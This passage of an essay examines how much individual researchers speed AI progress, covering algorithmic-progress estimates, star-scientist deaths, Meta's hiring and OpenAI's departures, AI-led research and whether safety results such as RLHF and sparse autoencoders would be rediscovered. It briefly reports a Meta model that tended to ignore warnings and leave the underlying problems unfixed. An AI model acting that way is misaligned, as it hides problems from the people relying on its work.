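There may also be more than two such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times at large scales, both growing with compute.

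### The dispute over the rate of progress

*The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of how fast methods improve range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. Some come from statistical models like Ho's. Others, such as one by Aaron Scher, are based on how fast the least compute used to reach a certain score falls from one period to the next. This second method can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 5^12-fold, or about 244-million-fold, improvement per year.

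| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | not given per year |

Ho says the evidence, including his own, is weak. His 2024 paper assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

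Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the rate depends on what new models are compared with. If a company found nothing new for years and simply trained larger and larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, its methods would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard model. AI researchers attribute whatever progress they can't explain by compute to better algorithms, much as economists attribute whatever growth they can't explain by labour and capital to technical progress. This method fails if the value of an algorithm depends on compute.

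Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to calling this unexplained part "algorithmic progress" because he thinks much of it comes from better training data. The newest direct test, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), supports him. It combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Better text gave a gain of a factor of 12.0, and better designs a factor of 3.7. Together they gave a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 per year, much less than their product of 44.

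This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the Transformer already existed by 2019. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the work on model designs, since much of it let companies train large models without the training breaking down. Careful filtering of training text may matter less for large models, which have room to also learn from poorer text.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts most of Gundlach and colleagues' account. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method have added perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. He thinks higher estimates partly count the same progress twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the chips may spend more time waiting for one another. Fixing this is valuable, but if an estimate includes both the full power of the extra chips and the gain from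 the fix, it counts part of that power twice.

As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), engineering (2.5) and better data (8). He chose these guesses to fit the total, and he says he has never trained a language model. One commenter listed more than a dozen recent methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and one of the researchers replied that those methods came after the period they were studying.

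### What scale means for individual influence

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the people who found the Transformer could have had far more influence than those who made most other improvements. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold per year, so the Transformer's 352-fold gain equals about four years of that growth. The Chinchilla rebalancing equals eleven months, and all the smaller improvements together equal eight months, six of which come from mixture-of-experts designs.

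These figures are upper limits on the discoverers' contribution, because they assume nobody else would have had the idea by 2023. If another team had found the Transformer in 2019 instead of 2017, companies would have had less efficient models for two years and GPT-3 might have come later, but by 2023 their methods could have been just as good.

Growth in compute also makes ideas easier to discover later. Forethought argues that a bad implementation of the Transformer in 2026 might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and that nobody could miss a difference that large. Recognising an idea takes less research taste once its advantage is obvious. Someone with unusually good taste may find the idea early, but their lead is unlikely to last if everyone's compute keeps growing.

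The Transformer was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in very small experiments, so a researcher with a modest budget could have seen its promise. The error in OpenAI's rule, by contrast, was almost invisible below 10^20 operations. As Byrnes points out, finding it required many expensive training runs, and DeepMind found it fairly soon after it began to matter. That discovery depended much more on compute than on any one person's insight.

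Josephson thinks the most valuable methods generally need a lot of compute to discover. He and his colleagues tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5, while he estimates that methods that depend on compute give gains of 10 to 50 or more. One of his examples of a compute-dependent method is multi-query attention, which saves memory. It seemed to offer little when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

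Josephson discusses an objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders can get. Extrapolation is also unreliable. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Someone who can tell which ones will work at large scale saves the company a lot of compute, and this skill may be the most valuable form of research taste.

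Whoever controls the compute also decides when a known idea produces large gains. Without larger training runs, the Transformer would have reached only a fraction of its 352-fold advantage, however good its researchers were. An executive or investor who brings such a run forward by a year can therefore affect the frontier as much as a researcher can. But compute isn't the only factor. DeepSeek-V3 took about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, on less powerful chips, and still became one of the best models of its time. Josephson credits its methods, including its mixture-of-experts design and a form of attention that needs less memory. He adds that the most important of these methods work best at scale, so even DeepSeek-V3 needed more compute than most researchers will ever have.

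## What happens when leading researchers are hired, leave or die

If a company's results depend mostly on its chips, it should be able to lose its best researcher without much harm. The ideal test would remove leading researchers at random, then compare their colleagues and fields with similar ones that had lost nobody. Economists have come close to this test by studying scientists who died suddenly, since such deaths are unrelated to how well the research was going.

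### Colleagues of scientists who died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States and identified 112 who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research, whose colleagues could not have foreseen the death. These stars had an average of 47 coauthors each at American medical schools. The researchers matched each coauthor with a similar scientist who had worked with a star who lived, and compared how the two groups' output changed after the star's death.

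After the star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5–8% and did not recover. For 47 coauthors, that decline is roughly equal to losing the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the star's own work.

The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas. The drop was larger for those who worked on similar topics to the star, and for coauthors of the most cited stars. It was no larger when the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, which suggests that the coauthors had not mainly lost access to money. The difference between close and recent collaborators and others was small and could have been chance, whereas it should have been large if the coauthors had lost a skill that a joint project needed. Azoulay and colleagues call the stars an "irreplaceable source of ideas", which may be true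 for the people around them, but this doesn't show whether the field could replace them.

### Outsiders move in

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied that question with a larger group of 452 stars who died while still active. They used software that finds papers on similar subjects to divide each star's recent work into narrow subfields, and counted the papers other people published in each. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive.

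Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the total rose by around 5%, which could be due to chance. The increase was largest among papers that later became highly cited.

| Papers by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| All | +9% |
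| Least cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile of citations | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the new papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas, many from other fields, and built less on the star's work.

These outsiders seem to have stayed away because of the star. Few of the stars could have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels in their last five years, and only three edited journals. But outsiders' papers rose by about 13% where the star had an above-average citation record and by only 4% where the star did not. Outsiders also moved in less where the star's collaborators held a large share of the subfield's funding, although that difference is less certain.

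On this evidence, a subfield's leading scientist hardly affects the amount of work done in it, but does affect the direction of that work. This complicates estimates of a star's counterfactual impact, because losing the star means losing their future discoveries but also allows discoveries by people whom the star would have discouraged.

The 5% rise does not show that science is better off without its stars, because Azoulay and colleagues left the star's own papers, the most direct loss, out of the counts. The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, so other subfields lost some of their work. The largest increases came where the star's research had already been losing momentum, and a star's last years may be a poor guide to their contribution over a career. Only 41% of the 452 stars died suddenly, although the main results held for sudden and expected deaths separately.

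The study also counts papers rather than discoveries. Nobody checked whether the newcomers found what the star would have found next, so the study can't provide a rediscovery rate. A subfield could publish as many papers as before, and one particular result could still take decades to appear.

### From medical schools to AI companies

The loss of ideas among close colleagues probably carries over to AI companies, where people also learn a great deal from those working on neighbouring problems. The arrival of outsiders is less likely to carry over, because training frontier models takes an enormous number of chips, whereas a biologist can enter a new subfield with an ordinary laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the rules for access to expensive research equipment will probably favour insiders. They also leave open whether their findings apply to industry, where companies choose problems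 partly by what will sell.

Research built on large clinical trials is the closest thing to a capital-intensive field in their data. The effects there were about the same size as elsewhere, but only 10% of the subfields were of this kind, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

A bigger difference is that researchers who leave an AI company usually go to work for another one. Their future work, along with much of what they have learned, then goes to a competitor, whereas everyone loses the future work of a researcher who dies. A resignation can therefore change which company leads without changing when the frontier reaches a given level.

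Hiring a star may not help existing staff much. In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) studied universities that hired stars in evolutionary biology. The output of existing staff did not rise overall, because colleagues in related areas did better and colleagues in unrelated areas did worse. Universities have limited posts and laboratory space, and AI companies have limited chips. If a famous new researcher takes a large share of these, other people's experiments have to wait.

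### What high pay proves

In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier companies earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Ho argues that this doesn't mean they are at least ten times as good, because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

In Rosen's theory, small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a large market and buyers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1%, but he got far more than 1% more attention than the runner-up, and watching two slightly slower sprinters is no substitute for watching him. A truck driver can serve only one customer at a time, so the best-paid drivers earn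 only modestly more than typical ones.

AI research meets the first condition because a few models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so one improvement can reach all of them. As a rough example, if a company spends $10 billion on compute and one researcher makes all of it 1% more productive, that improvement is worth about $100 million to the company, several times the pay that Ho estimates.

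The same 1% looks much smaller when measured in time. The compute used to train notable models has recently grown about 4.1-fold per year, and at that rate it rises by 1% in two and a half days. A company could therefore reasonably pay someone $100 million for bringing its progress forward by less than a week.

The second condition is harder to establish. Ho says that companies can run only so many large experiments, so choosing them well matters more than having many people. In his example, a company runs ten experiments, and a superstar learns something from three of them while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two. This assumes that they think alike. If each learned from two of the ten at random, a pair would learn from 3.6 on average, more than the superstar. Companies that hire people with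 similar training may be causing some of the scarcity that makes superstars expensive.

Competition raises pay further. A company with the best model can charge extra for it until a rival catches up. Suppose the extra revenue is $1 billion a month, the company needs 12 months to build its model, and its rival will be ready after 14. The company earns an extra $2 billion. If it finishes in 11 months instead, it earns an extra $3 billion, so cutting development time by about 8% raises the reward by 50%. Small differences in skill can therefore be worth a lot to a company even if they have little effect on the field.

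This would also explain why AI companies spend so heavily on compute while keeping their research teams fairly small. If additional researchers could easily replace compute, companies should be hiring many more of them. New companies with enough money have also repeatedly got close to the frontier, which would be surprising if only a handful of people knew how to do it. Neither fact is conclusive, because teams would also be small if only a few people were any good, and the new companies often began by hiring people from the old ones.

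Ho gives other reasons for the gap in pay. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and some of them manage large teams. Their knowledge is valuable to a company that hires them, even if they have no special talent. Companies may also overestimate how much the best researchers matter. High pay is good evidence that companies think a slight lead is valuable, but we can't infer from it whether a researcher is twice or a hundred times as good as a typical colleague.

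### Meta's new team

Meta has run the most expensive test of whether a company can reach the frontier by hiring. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rebuilt its AI organisation after its Llama 4 models were poorly received in 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, in their view just to get its head, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from one of its labs. It offered other researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, sometimes more than $1 billion. By the end of June 2025 it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, most of them from OpenAI. Jason Wei, who argues that a researcher's few best works are what count, joined later.

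The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. On most tests it did worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two downloadable Chinese models released at about the same time. By contrast, two of Meta's Llama 3 models had been the best of their kind when they came out. Kan and colleagues tried the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, shortly before its release in July. They judged it roughly equal on autonomous tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months old. Some of their engineers noticed that it tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing the underlying problem. Kan and colleagues don't expect Meta to match OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of 2026, even if all goes well.

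About a year after the hiring began, Meta had a model that was some months behind the leaders, as were the best open models. This counts against the idea that a dozen or so star researchers can quickly put a company in the lead. It is weaker evidence about what they can do in three years, since a new team has to build its tools and data before it can train a model. Kan and colleagues argue that Meta's rate of improvement matters more than its current position.

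If Meta does catch up, it will be hard to say why. It is building five data-centre sites of at least a gigawatt each, and Kan and colleagues project that by the end of 2026 it will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of that will go to advertising and recommendations, but they expect the part left for training to be comparable to what the two leaders have. Meta has also told about 3,000 engineers to create training tasks full-time, and it records how employees use their computers so that it can turn real office work into more of them. (Kan and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of companies' computing power, so they have some reason to emphasise that part of the story.)

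A made-up example shows how little of a model's improvement might be due to the new researchers. Suppose that Meta's next model performs as if it had 20 times the training compute of an earlier one. If Meta used 5 times as much compute, and methods available to everyone made that compute 3 times as productive, those two factors account for a 15-fold gain. That leaves a factor of 1.33 for everything specific to Meta, including the training tasks as well as the people.

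A comparison with other companies suggests that neither good researchers nor compute is enough alone. According to Kan and colleagues, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has so many chips that it sells about $26 billion a year of computing power to Anthropic and Google, yet it isn't one of the two leaders. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology but lost its early lead in AI programming tools. The Chinese companies have good researchers but too few chips. The comparison is rough, because these companies also differ in management, products and much else.

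If certain people matter a great deal, a company's models should improve more than its compute predicts after those people join, and less after they leave. Nobody outside the companies has the records to check this well.

### OpenAI after its departures

OpenAI went through the reverse of Meta's experiment in 2024, losing four of its leaders in about five months. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left in May. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced in September that they were leaving.

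Two years later, OpenAI had the highest score on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On tests of software engineering, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164. OpenAI clearly did not collapse, but its two-point lead on the general index is narrow and may not be meaningful.

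OpenAI presented the o1 reasoning model in the same month that Murati and McGrew announced their departures, so most of the work on it must have been done earlier. GPT-6 Astra is much better evidence of how OpenAI does without them, but by then the company also had far more compute and had hired many other people, and the leaders who left had already helped to train their successors. OpenAI might have been further ahead if they had stayed. We can't make a comparison like the one with matched scientists, because there is no second OpenAI that kept its leaders.

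Some of the damage may also have been matched by gains elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now OpenAI's closest rival. Their departures had a very large effect on which companies lead. It is less clear that they changed how soon anyone reached a given level of capability, since both companies are now about equally far along. Murati founded Thinking Machines, and Meta has since hired a co-founder and several early members from it. When researchers move between companies like this, an idea that one company loses will often turn up at another.

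### Research taste and the wait for compute

Research taste is probably what companies most want when they hire a star. The 2025 forecasting scenario *AI 2027* puts the difference between a company's median and best researchers at a factor of about three, which is an estimate rather than a measurement. Ho knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, because the available tests use small, isolated tasks that have little in common with running a large project.

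How much a factor of three matters to the company depends on how much the best researcher controls. Suppose a hundred people each direct an equal share of the compute, and 99 of them get 1 unit of progress out of it while the best gets 3. If the best one leaves and an ordinary researcher takes over that share, the company's progress falls from 102 units to 100, or by 2%. Suppose instead that the best researcher decides how to use all the compute, and the next in line would get 2.5 units per share instead of 3. If the best one leaves, progress falls by 17%, even though the successor is much closer in ability. On these numbers, a researcher's taste matters most when they have authority over other people's experiments.

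Researchers tend to see compute as the main limit. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each person at their company replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking but no extra compute. Most named the time experiments take to run as the biggest obstacle, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments.

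They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. If every doubling of research labour speeds up progress by the same proportion, that range implies a speedup of only 7–36% per doubling. This conversion is rough, since the first doubling might well help more than the tenth. The number of researchers would then matter fairly little, though their quality might still matter a lot.

The five disagreed about how much difference better choices of experiments would make. One thought that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and that random variation in the results limits how good anyone can become. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so someone who picked more of those would make a large difference. Small experiments can also mislead a good researcher. For instance, training on human ratings might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even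 though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The interviewers reached these five people through their own networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews date from March 2024, before reasoning models, and the scenario they discussed has since become less hypothetical.

### When AI does the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic made this measurement itself, with its own models doing the rating, so the figures are better evidence of a rapid rise than of the exact level. OpenAI also said in September that AI systems could now do well-defined research tasks under human direction, but that people still set its research priorities.

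The little independent evidence available also suggests that AI is better at doing experiments than at interpreting them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence of what is typical, and researchers may be especially critical of a machine's answer to their own question.

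If AI takes over the programming before it acquires good taste, the people who have taste could become more influential for a while. Ho expects this because each of them will be able to direct many AI assistants, and he thinks their pay will rise further. But every assistant's experiments need chips, so a researcher with a thousand assistants may only have a longer list of experiments waiting to run. Phil Trammell, also at Epoch AI, adds that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results. And once AI systems choose experiments as well as the best people do, every company with access to those systems will have the same skill, and a star researcher will add little.

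AI can already make improvements that might be large enough to justify a star researcher's pay. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better programs, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. At a company that spent $10 billion on training, that would be worth $100 million, as much as the researcher in the earlier example.

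It is less clear that such gains have sped up discovery as a whole. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used public records to check whether the pace had changed since the start of 2026. It found the sharpest acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. For example, people reported 9 in the program cURL in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Mathematics has probably sped up too. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, but such lists are short, and it is hard to say how many solutions would have been normal.

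METR found no clear acceleration in the third area it examined, the improvement of algorithms, which is the closest to AI research. It looked at seven long-running records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best known limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013, and none of that gain came from a language model. AI has contributed to two of the seven records, but not enough to visibly change the trend.

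METR finds this puzzling because researchers have reported AI systems that beat the previous best result on every optimisation problem they tried. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Another is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret, in which case public records would omit the discoveries that matter most for the frontier. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warns that some mistakes probably remain.

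Academic papers show little sign of faster progress either, and the clearest effect of language models on research so far may be that more people write papers about them. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that mathematical errors had not become rarer.

Public records also change quickly. METR noted in August 2026 that every improvement in the limit on matrix multiplication had come from a human proof. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then reported in *Import AI 470* that researchers had lowered the limit by a further 0.00016, and that AlphaEvolve was responsible for about 40% of the reduction. The reduction was less than half the average size of the previous six. Clark suspects that AI speeds up each kind of work suddenly, once models become good enough at it. The figures for vulnerabilities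 would fit that view, but they show only one sudden rise, which doesn't establish a pattern.

Some recent discoveries needed little expertise from the person who asked for them. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked a Claude model to find vulnerabilities overnight and had a working attack by morning. METR points out that this can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. But if a one-paragraph request is enough, anyone with the same model could make it, and the rediscovery rate for such results should be very high. The rate would stay low for questions that nobody thinks to ask, unless AI systems also start to choose questions themselves.

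## Whether AI safety results would have been found anyway

Safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't, may have an unusually large share of questions that nobody thinks to ask. Fewer people work on it than on making models more capable. The commercial rewards are also weaker, since a company can sell a better model immediately, while a method for detecting deception in future models has no obvious customers. Many safety problems look important only once models are capable enough to exhibit them, which makes early work on them fragile in Clancy's sense. If this is right, safety results have a lower rediscovery rate than capability results, and one good researcher can speed up their discovery by more.

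The opposing argument is that many safety methods also make products work. A company that sells an assistant needs it to follow instructions and not make things up, so it would pay for methods that achieve this even if nobody there worried about more serious harms. Researchers who work on such methods face the same competition as other AI researchers. The argument from neglect would then apply only to safety work that companies have no use for.

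Nobody has measured rediscovery rates for safety research as Hill and Stein did for protein structures, so the comparison has to rely on individual cases.

### Ten teams or one

Suppose that any team working on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it each year, and that ten teams are working on a method that companies want. If one team is removed, the chance that at least one of the other nine succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%. The mean wait is 1/0.61, or about 1.6 years, compared with 1.5 years for all ten, so the tenth team brings the method forward by about five weeks.

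Now suppose that only one team is working on a neglected question. How much time it gains depends on when other people become interested.

| | Mean wait with the team | Mean wait without it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten teams from the start | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 5 weeks |
| One team; one more starts after ten years | 8.3 years | 20 years | 11.7 years |
| One team; ten more start after three years | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 9 months |

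Working on the neglected question gains far more time in both cases, but the gain falls from almost twelve years to nine months if many other researchers take up the question early. The value of the answer also matters, because researchers may have good reason to neglect a question.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. The modern version goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person watches two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each clip a score *r* and learns to predict the person's choice:

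P(first clip preferred) = e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring option is 73%. The robot then practises on its own, trying to get high scores from the reward model, so people need to judge less than 1% of what it does. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) built on earlier work. Christiano and colleagues write that they follow "the same basic approach" as papers that Akrour and others published in 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to scale it up. Akrour's tasks had four degrees of freedom, while some of theirs had dozens. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, lists five papers on learning from preferences published from 2012 to 2016.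 Without the 2017 paper, someone else would very probably have combined this work with deep neural networks.

The step to language looks like a real case of simultaneous discovery. In September 2019, two teams reported training a reward model on human judgements of summaries and then using reinforcement learning to produce summaries that the model scored highly. The papers were *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI, and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, by Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019). The OpenAI team calls the other paper "concurrent work".

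Ziegler and colleagues thought that learning rewards from language would help make reinforcement learning safe as well as practical, while Böhm and colleagues, at universities in Darmstadt and Israel, only wanted better summaries. Researchers usually trained reinforcement learning systems for summarisation to maximise ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. But human raters judged that more than half of the summaries ROUGE rated as good were not. In their related work section, Böhm and colleagues trace the idea to other research on rewards and feedback and don't mention the 2017 paper. This is good evidence that people with no interest in AI safety would have found the method.

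The two versions were only partial substitutes, though. The Darmstadt team used ratings of 2,500 summaries and left its underlying language model unchanged. OpenAI collected 60,000 comparisons for its summaries and retrained GPT-2 itself, with a penalty that stopped the model from drifting too far from ordinary text. It also tested other kinds of writing, and it is much easier to see how OpenAI's work could lead to a general assistant.

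### What Christiano's work changed

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) gives an unusually detailed account of his own counterfactual impact. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would move on to harder methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers.

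Christiano's critics say that RLHF mainly made AI more useful and profitable, which sped up progress towards dangerous systems. Christiano replies that RLHF mattered little to the companies' revenue at first, and that as it became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

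One critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger, because RLHF had made ChatGPT possible. He pointed out that apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had built an RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI. He put the gap between the releases at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which helps his argument. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good" anyway. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that he would be more impressed by RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano.

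The Darmstadt team worked independently, but it was a long way from building a chatbot. The leading labs were closely connected. Geoffrey Irving, who started a team at OpenAI in 2018 to fine-tune language models, later moved to DeepMind, while Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. A later RLHF system at either company would therefore be weak evidence of independent discovery. RLHF would almost certainly have been developed anyway, but a version good enough for a popular product might well have taken at least a year longer.

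That delay would have mattered less if companies had a good alternative to RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. His critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Gwern guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Bing behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable, which would be strong evidence against Christiano's view if Gwern's guess were right.

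Once Christiano and the critic agreed on what counted as investment in AI, their views were closer than they had seemed. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 1–4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8–16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF would be at least 4–8 weeks.

Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have been neutral. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters."

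It is right to measure a result's impact by how much sooner it arrived, but this applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers got an extra year to study models trained with it, and companies got an extra year to sell them. Christiano has to show that the extra year of research did more good than the extra year of sales did harm.

Christiano says safety researchers could not use much of that head start because most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on models like GPT-3. He finds this the most compelling argument against his impact. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

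Training models on preferences is now routine, and any lead the first RLHF researchers had disappeared long ago. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, and many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction among the activations, the numbers its neurons produce. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and then reconstructs the original as *ĥ*. Training minimises

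‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values in *z*)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A layer with 1,000 activations might get 16,000 possible features, with only 50 in use for any one word. Researchers then look at the text that activates each feature to work out what it represents.

Two groups published work using sparse autoencoders to find features in language models within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came out in September, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October. Cunningham's team hoped the method would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which might make it possible to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone.

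Either group could have replaced the other, but they did not work independently. Both followed an earlier report from the company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Sharkey also coauthored Cunningham's paper, and Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, commented on the report. Bricken repeated some of its experiments, according to the post *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, which describes the method as working on simulated data but at first performing poorly on real models.

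The underlying mathematics dates from the 1990s, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that Yun and others had applied a similar technique to a language model in 2021. Losing one of the two teams in autumn 2023 would therefore have delayed the field by weeks. The researchers who posed the problem were probably harder to replace than those who solved it. Losing Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition might have caused a longer delay, because Conjecture's report cites that work as the reason for seeking such a method.

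Many researchers have since worked on sparse autoencoders, even though no major product depended on them in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites attempts to use them for search, choosing training data and making models forget information. Some of these uses would interest a company with no safety team.

The value of the early start is less clear. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained models and models with random parameters. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Researchers were still trying to make the method more robust in 2026 (*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*).

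### Steering a model through its activations

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining it. In a simple version, a researcher records the model's activations on two contrasting sets of text, such as friendly and hostile messages, averages each set, and subtracts the hostile average from the friendly one. Adding the difference to the activations during a new conversation makes the model friendlier. For example, if the friendly average is (3, 1) and the hostile average is (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), and adding half of it changes activations of (2, 2) to (3, 1.5).

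At least three teams published methods for steering language models through their internal activations in 2023. Kenneth Li and colleagues used one to make answers more truthful, Alexander Turner and colleagues steered the tone and subject of GPT-2's writing, and Andy Zou and colleagues tried to control honesty and several other traits. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had extracted "steering vectors" from a language model in 2022. The later teams could have read the earlier papers, so the dates alone don't show how many of these discoveries were independent.

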